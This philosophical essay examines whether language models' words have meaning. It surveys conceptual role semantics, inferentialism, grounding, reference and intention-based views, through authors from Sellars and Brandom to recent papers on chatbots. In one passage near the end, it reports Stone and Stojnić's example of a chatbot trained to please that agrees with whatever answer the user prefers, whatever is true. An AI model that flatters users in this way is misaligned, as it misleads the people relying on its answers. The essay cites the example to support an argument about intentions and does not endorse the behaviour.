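*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) was the first prominent application of the theory to language models. It was a response to the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who had argued that a model trained only on text can't learn meanings because it never encounters what the words refer to.

Piantadosi and Hill deny that reference determines meaning. People understand "perpetual motion machine", though no such thing could exist. A postage stamp could be made of glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use a scent as one. Something is a stamp, roughly, because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. Once a model assigns a high probability to stamps going on letters for this purpose, it has part of the conceptual role of "stamp". We can find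 out whether it has this only by examining how its internal states relate to one another, not by looking at its architecture or training data. They think a model could learn such roles from text because human thinking produced the text, just as one can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon.

Since a network represents words as positions in a space, relations between concepts may appear there as distances and directions. Piantadosi and Hill cite several findings of this kind:

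- The positions of words reflect scales such as small to big and safe to dangerous.
- A model trained on text recovered much of the geometry of colour, meaning which colours are close to which, without having seen any.
- Researchers matched the word spaces of different languages well enough to translate between them, with no prior information about which words correspond.

They infer that models have some of what gives human concepts their content. They don't say models have all of it, and they mention weaknesses in inference, combining concepts and abstract reasoning. They also keep reference as one aspect of a word's role, which matters for some words and not others.

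Distances alone are weak evidence of a conceptual role. "Hot" and "cold" appear in similar sentences, so a model may place them close together, but that closeness doesn't show that being hot rules out being cold. Block's arrow had its content because of what it made the system do next, and a map of distances doesn't make the system do anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related point about later work, such as Gurnee and Tegmark's on places and times in Llama-2. A model may not use the information that researchers can read off its internal states.

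The warning applies to the colour result as it stands. It applies less to places, because researchers in the experiments Kim cites altered the neurons involved. Such interventions show what a state contributes to the model's answers, which is what the theory means by a role. They also provide the kind of evidence Ellie Pavlick asks for. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), she thinks researchers should study a model's representations to settle whether they have the structure that contact with the world is supposed to provide, and that thought experiments alone can't settle this.

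*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that Piantadosi and Hill run two questions together. Models plainly have systematic relations among their states, but whether such relations amount to human meaning is another matter, since human concepts also depend on bodily experience and on norms. It is true that no discovery about a model's geometry could prove conceptual role semantics. Piantadosi and Hill allow for this, since their conclusion is that models share the foundation of human meaning *if* the theory is correct. (The theory is easiest to believe for words like "and", which, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye note, don't refer to anything.)

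### Exchanging left and right

The main difficulty is that one pattern of relations can fit more than one subject matter. Suppose a system reasons about objects in a row, using only the words "left" and "right". If the cup is left of the plate, the plate is right of the cup. If the plate is also left of the jug, the cup is left of the jug. If we swap "left" and "right" throughout, every good inference is still good, so the pattern doesn't determine which word means left.

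One reply is that real patterns are much richer. English speakers also believe that most people write with their right hand and that the heart points to the left. Swapping "left" and "right" makes these sentences false, so only one interpretation makes everything the system accepts true. The translation result supports this reply. Researchers matched English words to French words without a dictionary, which they could not have done if the two patterns fitted each other equally well in many ways.

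But that result matches words with other words. In a mirror image of our world, most people would write with their left hand. Everything we believe about left and right would be true of that world too, if "left" stood for right and "right" for left. A rich enough pattern can therefore settle which word is which once we know that the system is about our world, but it can't settle whether it is. This is the Twin Earth problem again, and solving it takes a second factor, such as a history that connects the words with people who were looking at their own hands.

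The second factor may not have to add much. Piantadosi and Hill cite a study in which a few examples tying words to what they describe were enough to align a model's structure with the real one. The model had the pattern before it was given those examples, but the two sides disagree about whether the pattern was about the world at that point.

Richer conceptual roles also make it harder for two people to share a concept. Block notes that if only inferences that look like definitions count, such as the one from "cat" to "animal", then "cat" and "dog" have the same role. Adding the inference from "cat" to "probably able to purr" separates them. But once ordinary beliefs count, people who disagree about tigers have different concepts of a tiger. Block suggests asking how similar two people's meanings are instead of whether they are exactly the same. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore regard this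 difficulty as a reason to reject the whole approach.

### When an inference is wrong

Brandom would say that the theory cannot account for mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* calls Block and Harman naturalists, who explain content by the inferences a thinker makes or is disposed to make, and Brandom a normativist, who explains content by the inferences thinkers ought to make.

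Suppose Tom thinks that whales are fish, and infers from "That is a whale" that the animal has gills. If all his inferential dispositions count, this one is part of his concept's role, so that role differs a little from the role of a zoologist's concept. When Tom learns that whales aren't fish, the role changes. Block can still say that Tom's conclusion is false, because the second factor connects Tom's word with whales, and whales have no gills. But he can't yet say that the inference goes against the content of Tom's own concept, because the inference helps make up that content.

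Block saw the problem in 1986, when he asked whether roles should include well-known fallacies and declined to answer. In *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (1997), he mentions two ways to avoid it. A theorist could idealise, as physicists do when they ignore friction to state the law of falling bodies, or could count only the basic inferences that explain the others. Either might exclude Tom's inference without mentioning norms. But the theorist would then have to say in purely causal terms which idealisation is right, the same difficulty Horwich has with favourable conditions.

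For Brandom, Tom's inference breaks a norm but doesn't change it. By calling the animal a whale, Tom has committed himself to its being a mammal, whatever he goes on to infer. The zoologist can therefore correct him, rather than just note that he uses the word differently. Suppose that further training makes a language model disposed to draw the same inference. If all the model's dispositions help determine its concepts, the training has changed its concept of a whale, if it has one. On Brandom's account, the word "whale" has the same content as before, and anyone who uses it to draw the model's conclusion is making a mistake.

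## Whether inference can fix meaning without reference to the world

Some critics deny that inferences alone can give words their meaning, even if we count only the inferences people ought to make, as Brandom does. Their objections bear on two claims that Murzi and Steinberger (2015) distinguish in *Inferentialism*. The first is that inferential roles determine what words mean, and the second is that understanding a word is knowing its inferential role. A theory could be right about meaning and wrong about understanding, just as chemistry can explain what makes something gold without explaining what a jeweller has to know.

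### Brown cows

People understand sentences they have never encountered. The usual explanation is that language is *compositional*, which means that the meaning of a sentence depends only on the meanings of its words and how they are combined. Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, argue that inferential roles are not compositional. From "This is a brown cow" we may infer "This is an animal", because of the word "cow", and "This is not green", because of the word "brown". But someone who thinks that brown cows are dangerous will also infer "This is dangerous", which neither word accounts for.

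Suppose a district has 1,000 cows, ten of them brown, and 10,000 brown things in all. Nine of the brown cows are dangerous, and no other cow or brown thing is. Then fewer than 1% of cows and fewer than 0.1% of brown things are dangerous, but 90% of brown cows are. Nobody could work out that last figure from what is true of cows in general and of brown things in general. So if meanings are compositional and inferential roles are not, meanings can't be inferential roles.

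An inferentialist could count only *analytic* inferences, which are good purely because of what the words mean, like the one from "cow" to "animal". But many inferentialists, including Brandom, agree with Quine that nobody can separate what holds because of meaning from what holds because of the facts. Fodor and Lepore conclude that these inferentialists must give up inferential roles, compositionality or Quine's doctrine.

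Brandom replies in *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges* (2007) that a theory can begin with whole sentences and still explain new ones. Suppose a child has learned to use "Rex is asleep", "Rex is hungry" and "Felix is asleep". By comparing what follows from each, we can work out what "Felix" and "hungry" contribute, and from that the role of "Felix is hungry", which the child has never heard. Brandom compares this with chemists who first explain how gases behave by their molecules, and later explain the molecules, including ones nobody has observed, by their atoms.

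This shows that starting from sentences is compatible with understanding new ones, but it doesn't answer the cow example. Brandom concedes this and gives his own example. If an apple is ripe, it doesn't follow that it is red, and the same is true if it is a McIntosh, but it does follow if the apple is both. He thinks languages are less compositional than Fodor and Lepore suppose, and that we sometimes have to look at apples to learn what a new sentence implies. In *Brandom Beleaguered* (2007), Fodor and Lepore answer that speakers look at the world to find out which sentences are true, not what they mean. Someone who has never seen a McIntosh understands "Ripe McIntosh apples are red" well enough to check whether it is true.

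Brandom can say that such a person partly understands the sentence, because she can start from the inferences she projects from familiar words. This account of understanding is sensible, but it makes some inferences matter more to understanding than others, a distinction he had hoped to avoid. His reply therefore defends the claim about what speakers know less well than the claim that inferential roles determine meaning.

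### If every inference counts

Sellars counted an inference as part of a concept only if it would still hold in different circumstances. If the coin in Anna's pocket were copper, it would melt at about 1,083 °C, so the inference from "copper" to "melts at about 1,083 °C" belongs to the concept of copper. Every coin in her pocket may be copper, but a nickel wouldn't become copper if she put it there, so the inference from "in Anna's pocket" to "copper" doesn't belong. Fodor and Lepore object that the test lets in too much. A timetable that has the train arriving at six supports the claim that the train would be here by now if it had been on time, but this is hardly part of the concept of a train. The test also implies that each new law of nature changes our concepts. Yet the people who discovered the specific gravity of water learned something about water and didn't start talking about something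 else.

Brandom counts all the inferences toward meaning, a position known as *holism*. But people with different beliefs draw different inferences. If any difference in belief changes what words mean, then no two people ever share a belief, nobody contradicts anybody, and nobody can change their mind about a claim, because afterwards it would be a different claim. The physicist Ernest Rutherford, for example, thought that electrons orbit the nucleus. If he meant something else by "electron" than we do, then we aren't disagreeing with him when we say that electrons don't orbit the nucleus.

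The fact that Rutherford too would have inferred that an electron has a negative charge doesn't show that his meaning was similar to ours, because "charge" also had a different role for him, as did every other word we might use to describe the similarity. Brandom answers that he and Rutherford at least share sounds and situations. Both say "electron" when lightning flashes, and both keep their hands off a bare piece of metal after saying that a strong current runs through it. Fodor and Lepore reply that making a sound when lightning flashes is not yet applying a word to it, and that not touching something is not yet avoiding it. They are right. Shared sounds and movements are good evidence that two people mean the same thing, but we can describe them as "applying" and "avoiding" only if we already take the people to have something in mind.

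Brandom's better reply relies on norms. Someone who calls a coin copper has committed herself to its melting at 1,084 °C, even if she has never heard of melting points. People with very different beliefs about copper can therefore share the concept, because the same norm binds all of them. Communication then consists in keeping track of two points of view. If a hunter says he is going to shoot that deer, and Anna sees that the animal is a horse, she can use his beliefs to predict that he will fire and her own to predict that he will hit a horse. She can also say that he believes *of a horse* that it is a deer. Brandom compares this to Fred Astaire and Ginger Rogers, who share one dance while making different steps.

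This explains how people who disagree can still mean the same thing. But it makes the shared role depend on which background claims are true, so the actual melting point of copper helps determine what "copper" commits people to. Brandom accepts this, writing that "There is no inference without reference". He aims to explain what we do when we talk about reference, rather than derive reference from something that lacks it. Holism remains hard to believe as an account of understanding. Murzi and Steinberger point out that it would be odd if understanding "measurable cardinal", a term from set theory, depended on seeing that if Puck is a cat, then Puck is an animal.

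### Tonk and the snowcap

Some rules of inference give a word no usable meaning. Prior's "tonk" allows the step from "Rex is a dog" to "Rex is a dog tonk the moon is made of cheese", and from there to "The moon is made of cheese". Belnap's test excludes "tonk" because of what it lets us prove. Dummett looked for the fault in the rules themselves. He wanted the rules for introducing a logical word to be in *harmony* with the rules for drawing conclusions from it, so that we can infer from a sentence exactly what its grounds justify. The rules for "and" meet this standard. If we combine *p* and *q* and then infer *p*, we already had *p*, so we can remove both steps. We can't do this with "tonk", because nothing before those steps supported the claim about cheese. The rules for drawing conclusions can also be too weak. If "*p* and *q*" allowed us to infer *p* but not *q*, we could not rebuild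 the sentence from what we had inferred.

Harmony seems to count against classical logic as well. Classical logicians infer *p* from "not not *p*". But the usual ground for "not *p*" is that *p* leads to a contradiction, so the harmonious rule for using "not *p*" only lets us derive a contradiction from "not *p*" and *p* together. That rule doesn't let us infer *p* from "not not *p*", and Dummett took this to be a fault in the classical rule. According to Murzi and Steinberger, logicians have since found harmonious rules for classical negation by treating denial as a speech act alongside assertion. So harmony can exclude "tonk" without deciding which logic is correct.

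Those who explain meaning by truth can say more briefly what is wrong with "tonk". For its rules to preserve truth, "A tonk B" must be true whenever A is true and false whenever B is false. When A is true and B is false, the sentence would have to be both true and false. An inferentialist can accept this and attribute it to the rules' lack of harmony, so the example doesn't favour either side.

Harmony is too strict a requirement for words outside logic. Suppose some villagers call every white mushroom a "snowcap", and infer from "That is a snowcap" that it is safe to eat. The word lets them infer "safe" from "white", which they could not do before, but outside logic that alone is not a fault. The inference is bad because some white mushrooms are poisonous. No restriction on the form of the rules would reveal this, so the villagers have to learn it from the mushrooms. The reply to Prior is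 therefore convincing for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of rules linking sentences to sentences, but for words like "snowcap" the inferentialist again has to appeal to the world.

### Experts who reject the rule

The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson attacks the claim that understanding a word requires accepting certain inferences. As Murzi and Steinberger describe his method, he takes any inference that, according to some theory, everyone who understands a certain word must accept. He then imagines an expert who rejects the inference on theoretical grounds, which may be mistaken. The expert plainly understands the word, so Williamson concludes that understanding it can't require accepting the inference.

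The logician Vann McGee, an expert on the word "if", rejects *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer *q* from "if *p* then *q*" and *p*. His best-known example comes from the American presidential election of 1980. The Republican Ronald Reagan was well ahead in the polls, the Democrat Jimmy Carter was second, and John Anderson, another Republican, was far behind. It seemed true that if a Republican won, then if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. It also seemed true that a Republican would win. But hardly anyone would have concluded that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because Carter was much more likely to win than Anderson. McGee certainly understands "if", even though he may be wrong about what the example proves.

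Paul Boghossian replies that McGee understands "if" differently and so means something different by it. Murzi and Steinberger develop a version of this reply. Experts help to set the standard for a word, so experts who use it differently may in effect belong to different linguistic communities, as Dummett and the classical logicians perhaps do over "not". A layman who departs from the usual rule shares the experts' meaning if he accepts correction, but has his own understanding if he refuses it. Murzi and Steinberger acknowledge the awkward consequence that logicians who seem to disagree about a law would only mean different things by the same words. This is hard to accept in McGee's case, because he offered a counterexample in plain English to a rule that others accept for plain English. If he had meant something else by "if", it wouldn't have been a counterexample to anything they believed.

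Williamson's objection threatens Brandom less, because Brandom's theory doesn't require a speaker to accept any particular inference. If modus ponens is a norm for "if", it binds McGee even while he argues against it, and his colleagues may hold him to it. Williamson himself thinks that full understanding consists in full participation in a social practice, which is close to Brandom's view. The objection succeeds against any theory that makes one inference compulsory for everyone who understands a word, but it doesn't refute the claim that norms of inference determine what the word means. In a related proposal, *How to Use a Concept You Reject* distinguishes using a concept to describe the world from using it to report what someone thinks. A historian who would never call anyone a "Boche" can still understand a soldier's letter that uses the word and report what the soldier claims.

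### Does use lead to inference?

Even if inferentialism can survive these objections, it still needs a reason to put inference first. Brandom argues that a theory of meaning has to explain how people use language, and that inferring is something people do. MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, accepts this requirement but denies that it favours inference. People also make assertions, and truth is, in some sense, a standard for assertions. Donald Davidson explained meaning by truth conditions, yet he thought the only test of such an explanation was how well it made sense of what a speaker says and does.

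MacFarlane also points out that inferring has almost no place in Brandom's account. If Ann says "Rex is a dog", she is committed to "Rex is a mammal", but it doesn't follow that she should infer the second claim, because she might do better to withdraw the first. Nor do scorekeepers record how she arrived at a claim. If someone challenges Tom's statement that an apple is ripe, he can defend it by saying that the apple is a Winesap and red, and his score will be the same even if he actually went by the smell. MacFarlane imagines players who write sentences in a red column and a yellow column instead of talking about commitments and entitlements. As long as they move the sentences by Brandom's rules, and treat a sentence that is in the red column but not the yellow as grounds for a sanction, they are playing Brandom's game. So if anything in his theory connects meaning with use, it is scorekeeping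 rather than inferring.

Brandom could admit this and keep most of his theory, since the relations he calls inferential would still determine how the score changes. But he could no longer move directly from "use comes first" to "inference comes first". For MacFarlane, the crucial question is whether Brandom can explain treating someone as committed in practical terms, such as being allowed to punish them, without already relying on the notion of commitment. If he can't, a philosopher who starts from use has no compelling reason to give up truth conditions. Murzi and Steinberger describe a compromise in which an inferentialist accepts the ordinary semantics, on which "Paris" stands for a city, and appeals to inference only in the metasemantics, to explain why the word stands for that city.

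### Losing touch with things

The compromise still needs something that connects "Paris" to a city and not just to other words. John McDowell, Brandom's colleague at Pittsburgh, raised a similar worry in *Mind and World* (1994). He argued that if only a belief can be a reason for another belief, our thinking might be perfectly coherent and still not be constrained by anything outside it.

Brandom answers by including entry and exit transitions, which distinguish his strong inferentialism from hyper-inferentialism. He imagines a culture in which white is the colour of death and people shun anything associated with death. Someone there who sees a white cloth calls it by their word for white and keeps away from it. Seeing the cloth and keeping away from it are not sentences, but everyone who uses the word endorses the step from seeing to keeping away. Their talk is connected to the world because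 the word is correct only for white things.

This doesn't give McDowell everything he wanted. He thinks that seeing the cloth should itself be the speaker's reason for calling it white. For Brandom, the sight only prompts her to say so, and others count her as entitled to the claim because they think her reliable. But that dispute is about how perception justifies claims. The transitions do answer the worry that words connect only to other words, because a rule such as "call white things white" mentions white things. Sentence-to-sentence rules don't mention any, and Brandom himself thinks that such rules are enough only for logic and perhaps some of mathematics.

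### The octopus and the cat in the dictionary

A text-only model seems to use language without any such transitions. Bender and Koller made the point in 2020 with a thought experiment that Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, compares to the Chinese room. Two people stranded on separate islands talk to each other through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus that knows nothing of life above water taps the cable and learns to predict their messages so well that it can pose as one of them. Bender and Koller claim that it will never grasp what the messages mean. The deception fails when one of the islanders is attacked by a bear, grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon.

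Models trained on far more text than two castaways could exchange can now give sensible advice about bears and sticks, so the octopus argument's forecast of what models would be able to do no longer holds. The argument about meaning doesn't depend on that forecast, because an octopus that gave good advice would still never have encountered a bear. But the argument does assume that people's words can be about things only if they have had contact with those things, and people today can talk about Julius Caesar without having met him.

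Lyre uses *grounding* for what gives a system's words or states their meaning, and distinguishes three kinds. Functional grounding comes from relations among a system's own representations, social grounding from taking part in a community's use of words, and causal grounding from contact with things. He thinks the language models of early 2024 have a fair amount of functional grounding and a little social grounding. He also thinks they have an indirect form of causal grounding, since the people who wrote the training text had seen things such as bears and cities. His main evidence is that models develop internal maps, of colours for example, that match the structure of the world. A match alone doesn't make a map represent anything, but the indirect contact may supply what is missing, because the maps come from text by people who were describing the things mapped. His case for social grounding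 is weaker. He argues that models become participants as people find them useful and include them in their linguistic practices, and he compares the strongest models with young children. But people have included pocket calculators in their practice of counting without regarding them as participants.

In *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Havlík argues that language needs no grounding in things, and calls the idea that it does a myth. Borrowing an image from Rapaport, he says that we can't ground "cat" in the world any more than we can supply a real cat with every dictionary. When someone points and says "This is a cat", the learner connects the word with her internal representation of the animal, which keeps changing as she meets more cats. He concludes that the word has no fixed anchor outside her head, but this doesn't follow. The learner needs an internal representation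 to see the cat, but she sees the cat itself, and she may find out later that it was a young lynx. If the word stood for her representation, she couldn't have been wrong to call it a cat. Havlík also holds that even pure symbol-shuffling involves a minimum of meaning, because a machine must be able to tell three dots from three dashes in Morse code. But a vending machine can tell one coin from another without the coins meaning anything to it.

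### Whether "Peano" refers to Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) offer a more direct argument, which Baggio and Murphy summarise and criticise in *On the referential capacity of language models*. In their example, a friend called Luke texts "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Kurt Gödel proved this, so Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, even if he knows next to nothing about him. If ants had left a trail in the shape of that sentence, they would have said nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen cautiously conclude that a model is more like Luke than like the ants, because it gets the name from texts whose history of use leads back to Peano.

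Baggio and Murphy's best objection is that this covers only some words. A chain of uses may lead back to a man or to a substance such as water, but it is less clear what a chain for "democracy" would lead back to. What "here" and "us" refer to depends on who is speaking and where, and it is hard to say where a language model is. They also object, less persuasively, that models process tokens rather than words. GPT-4's tokeniser, for example, splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and such fragments need not have any history of reference. But a telegram can be about Peano even though the telegraph sends his name as dots and dashes.

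Baggio and Murphy's main objection is that words never refer. People refer, by means of concepts and intentions, and models have neither the intentions nor the right mental structures. But on this view the name "Peano" in a printed encyclopedia doesn't refer either, so the objection doesn't distinguish a machine's text from a person's. Baggio and Murphy acknowledge that if the name in a model's biography of Peano had nothing to do with him, nobody could say that the biography gets his life wrong. They therefore suggest that a model's text can be *about* electrons even though the model can't refer to electrons. That grants Mandelkern and Linzen nearly all they need for the text itself. It denies only that the model means anybody by the name, which Lederman and Mahowald also treat as a separate question. The remaining dispute is about what reference is, so more facts about how the model works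 would hardly settle it.

### Borrowed transitions and the model's own

An inferentialist can also appeal to the way speakers inherit meaning from one another. People blind from birth use the word "red" without having responded to anything red, and many people who talk about elms could not identify one. They rely on others who can. Strong inferentialism therefore can't sensibly require every speaker to make every entry transition herself. If it requires only that somebody in the practice make them, "red" in a model's output meets the requirement, because humans make those transitions. If each speaker must make some of her own, it is an open question whether a text-only model makes any.

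A text-only model has something like both entry and exit transitions for words such as "French", "comma" and "question", since text is a part of the world that it encounters. Given a message in French, it can report "Your message is in French" without inferring this from another claim, and after writing "I will answer in French" it can then do so. It has only the connections between sentences for "red", "rain" and "cow", so for those words it meets only the hyper-inferentialist's condition.

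Lyre imagines a man called Papageno who at first lives in a bare room with books, newspapers and a radio, but no pictures. Then he gets pictures and films, later he perceives the world directly, and finally he can move about and act in it. A text-only model is like Papageno in the bare room. The leading systems of late 2026 have more contact with the world than that, though they didn't gain it in the order of Lyre's story, since many of them can act without having a body. When Claude Fable 5 played Pokémon, it had to choose which button to press from raw screenshots. An agent that writes software runs a program, reads the error message, reports that a test has failed and changes the file. Even the word "here" is no longer a puzzle when such an agent writes "The error is here" next to a line of code.

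Brandom's entry transitions require a reliable response, whatever the signals are made of, so the fact that a picture reaches the network only as a list of numbers does not rule them out. A retina also sends the brain signals and not colours. Lyre raises a different doubt, that the pictures and films at this stage might all be fakes. This is a stronger reason to doubt what Papageno knows than what he means, since a child who has seen koalas only on television can still talk about koalas.

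It is more serious that the transitions might not belong together. If we put Brandom's parrot on top of a computer running a text-only model, the pair would have both the entry transition for "red" and the inferences, but neither of them would have the concept. Brandom needs a single use of "red" that someone can reach by looking, reason from, and act on. (Whether a machine's use of the word is also subject to norms depends on whether it can undertake commitments.)

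Researchers could test whether a system's transitions belong together in this way. They could use photographs alone to teach it an invented word, say "dax" for an unfamiliar tool, and then ask in writing whether a dax would fit into a teacup or roll off a sloping table. They could let it conclude that every dax has a handle, show it one without a handle, and see whether it gives up the conclusion. They could also look for the internal state that a red light produces in a system that drives a car, and alter that state. If the system then describes the light differently, draws different conclusions in writing and no longer brakes, the same state affects its descriptions, its inferences and its actions. If only the description changes, the system is closer to the parrot and the computer.

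"Left" and "right" provide a further test, since sentences alone can't show whether a model's words fit our world or its mirror image. Suppose a model controls a robot and is told to turn left. If it turns left, reports that the door is now on its right, and corrects the report when a camera shows that it isn't, then its own use of the words fits our world. If it can do this only after someone has programmed in which motor is on the left, the connection between its words and the world still comes from us.

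## Whether meaning begins in minds or in shared practice

The German word "Pferd" is about horses. Searle's explanation is that German speakers think about horses and use the word to express those thoughts. Sellars and Brandom are closer to the view that people can have thoughts with such definite content only because they have learned to use words. Chisholm (1984), in *The Primacy of the Intentional*, calls the choice between these explanations one of the most fundamental questions of contemporary philosophy. Like Searle, he puts thought first.

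### The letters between Chisholm and Sellars

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm argued about this with Sellars in letters they wrote in 1956 and published two years later. They agreed on a good deal. Tsuchiya, in *Meaning and Intentionality*, points out that both denied that a description of behaviour could replace talk of thinking and believing. One of Chisholm's reasons came from the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, who noticed that a thought can be about something that doesn't exist. Chisholm, in *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs*, gives the example of Diogenes, who could look for an honest man even if there were none, but could sit in a tub only if the tub existed.

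Words have this peculiarity too, and in the letters Chisholm asked whether it belongs first to living things or to certain marks and noises. He thought it plainly belongs first to living things. If there were no people and the shape "Hund" appeared in the sand, he argued, it wouldn't mean dog, but people without a language could still have thoughts, though cruder than ours.

Sellars had just written a story that suggests a different answer. He imagined ancestors of ours who could talk about the things around them and about what one another's sentences meant, but who had no notion of inner thoughts. They were puzzled that people also behave sensibly when silent. A genius called Jones then proposed that something like speech goes on inside people, which causes both their silent behaviour and their talk. His neighbours learned to apply the theory to one another, and in time to themselves.

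In the story, people understand what it is for a sentence to mean something before they have the concept of a thought. But according to Jones's theory, their thoughts had been causing their speech all along, so it doesn't follow that they spoke before they thought. Marras (2020) explains in *On Sellars' Linguistic Theory of Conceptual Activity* that Sellars was making a claim about the order in which we conceive of speech and thought, not the order in which they exist. He could therefore agree with Chisholm about the shape in the sand.

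Sellars's best argument is that we can already say about sentences what we say about thoughts, for instance that one contradicts another. These features are public in speech, so a child can learn about them and adults can correct her. Chisholm objects that putting language first makes the relation between "Pferd" and horses an ultimate fact that nobody can explain. But Sellars explains that to say "Pferd" means horse is to tell English speakers that the word does the same job in German as "horse" does in English, and we can go on to describe that job.

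Chisholm's best argument is a demonstration of how much one can explain without mentioning language. He starts with believing, and takes the simplest belief to consist in attributing a property to oneself. Beliefs about other things come next:

*x* attributes being *F* to *y* if there is a relation *R* such that *x* bears *R* to *y* alone, and *x* attributes to himself the property of bearing *R* to exactly one thing, which is *F*.

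Suppose exactly one person lives across the street from Chisholm. If he attributes to himself the property of living across the street from just one person, who is married, then he believes of that neighbour that she is married. The definition also separates beliefs that are easy to confuse. For example, suppose several doctors are wired to instruments, and a screen shows their results without names. One doctor points to a profile and says "That person has the disorder", unaware that the profile is his own. He believes something about himself, but he wouldn't say "I have the disorder". Chisholm turns to words only after explaining beliefs, and he holds that words refer to whatever the thoughts they express are about.

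The construction works, but it assumes that a believer can "grasp or conceive" properties such as being married. Sellars and Brandom want to explain what that grasp consists in. Their answer, which is plausible, is that someone who has it knows, for example, that a married person has a spouse and isn't a bachelor. But their account has difficulty with thinkers who can't speak. A dog that digs where it buried a bone seems to believe that the bone is there. Brandom can say that the dog has only sentience, or a belief of some simpler kind, but then he needs two kinds of belief where Chisholm needs one. Chisholm proposed to judge the two approaches by which yields the simpler scheme, and by that test his approach handles the dog better.

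Even a view that puts shared practice first can require more of a machine than producing sentences. Sellars assumed that people who speak meaningfully also think, so a program that produced sentences with nothing like thought behind them would lack something on his view as well as on Searle's.

### Which comes first, intention or commitment

Searle and Brandom agree that a speaker who asserts something commits herself to its truth. Searle thinks this commitment comes from the speaker's intention. Since Anna intends "It's raining" to be true only if it is raining, she can't be indifferent to whether it is. The Spanish speaker who was practising his vowels has no such intention, so he commits himself to nothing.

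In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom explains an intention as a commitment to do something. If Anna intends to go to Paris, she is committed to going to France, and her brother can fairly ask why she has booked a train to Brussels. The content of her intention therefore depends on what follows from it. For Brandom, this means we can't use intentions to explain where commitments come from.

Suppose a witness says in court, "The car was red", and when it turns out to have been blue, she explains that she was only practising her vowels. She would still be held to what she said. Someone who is plainly doing a vowel exercise would not be, which suggests that a private intention can't cancel a commitment by itself. Searle can answer that the court has every reason to disbelieve her, but that if she is telling the truth, she asserted nothing, however recklessly she behaved. That seems right too. We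 also treat slips of the tongue differently from changes of mind. Someone who says "rats" and immediately corrects it to "cats" hasn't withdrawn an opinion about rats. So Brandom's scorekeepers have to keep track of what speakers intend, and speakers can't intend to assert anything without some idea of what it would commit them to. Neither intention nor commitment looks like the foundation of the other.

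### The case that model outputs mean nothing

With a chatbot, it may be that nobody meant the sentence at all. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, set out three claims that can't all be true:

1. What chatbots output is meaningful.
2. It is meaningful only if the chatbot has communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that meaning requires intentions and that chatbots have none, so they conclude that chatbot outputs are meaningless.

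Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that meaning requires intentions because, in cases like Sita's "bat", the same words could say different things, and they hold that only the speaker's intention settles which of these she said. We would normally take "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" to mean that Maya was wearing the glasses. But if we know that Sita can see distant things only with her red glasses on, we may take the second sentence to be about Sita. If Malik is a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, who average between 102 and 109 centimetres, and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

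They then extend the point to all words. A string of letters has no meaning in itself and could belong to any of infinitely many possible languages. English conventions give it a standing meaning, but something has to connect a particular use of it with those conventions. In Canada, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear, while in Britain it may be about a car, so it matters which English the speaker intends to speak. Speakers don't have to think about conventions every time they talk. An *implicit* intention is enough, which consists in a thought leading to speech. What Sita means by "bat" depends on whether her concept of the animal or her concept of the sports equipment was part of the thought that led her to speak.

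The extension is the weaker part of the argument. Something must connect a use of a word with a convention, but a history of use might do this as well as an intention could.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models have no such intentions by comparing how Sita and a model answer someone who asks how to get from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. Sita remembers that the F train goes from Roosevelt Avenue to West 4th Street, and that belief leads her to say so. A model, they say, only predicts tokens and never consults a memory of Jackson Heights. They add that it encodes "bat" with the same vector whatever the word means, so nothing inside the model could determine which meaning it has.

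This last point holds only for the first step of the calculation. Attention then changes the word's vector according to the surrounding words, and Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that language models separate the senses of a word. Experiments on how Llama-2 represents locations also cast doubt on the claim that models store nothing about places.

Stone and Stojnić have better reasons for denying that chatbots have communicative intentions. The first is that training rewards whole texts that people like, whatever the texts say. Suppose a user writes "Which is right, P or Q? I think it's P." A chatbot trained to please may answer "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right, because training has favoured the word "Yes" rather than any particular message. The second reason is that someone who forms an intention settles on an outcome and stops considering conflicting alternatives,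 and it isn't clear that a chatbot does anything similar when it chooses words. This second reason is weaker now that AI agents work to a plan for days, but keeping to a plan still falls short of intending that a reader recognise what one is trying to tell them.

### Deference, conceptual roles and ersatz meaning

Mandelkern and Linzen, who compared a model with a man who knows almost nothing about Peano, think a model can use a name by relying on the community it got the name from. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that relying on others also requires an intention. They cite Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. She got the name from people talking about the emperor, but she doesn't use it to refer to him.

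Their reply to conceptual role semantics concerns the word "and". A model may follow the usual rules for the word, but a circuit whose output is on exactly when both inputs are on has the same structure, and its inputs may be only voltages. They say that this structure amounts to "and" only if it connects propositions, and that a model's outputs express none. The second claim is the conclusion they are defending, so the reply won't persuade anyone who thinks that roles give the other words their content too. It also doesn't answer Brandom, because what speakers ought to infer from "and" isn't a fact about the structure of any one system.

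People learn a lot from the outputs, which is odd if the outputs are meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers pretend the outputs have meaning. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot answers "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly". On their view, nothing makes "bat" stand for the animal here, but readers take it that way because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result *ersatz meaning*. They allow that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has real meaning, because the copier preserves what Carson wrote, whereas a photograph of the ant's trail has none.

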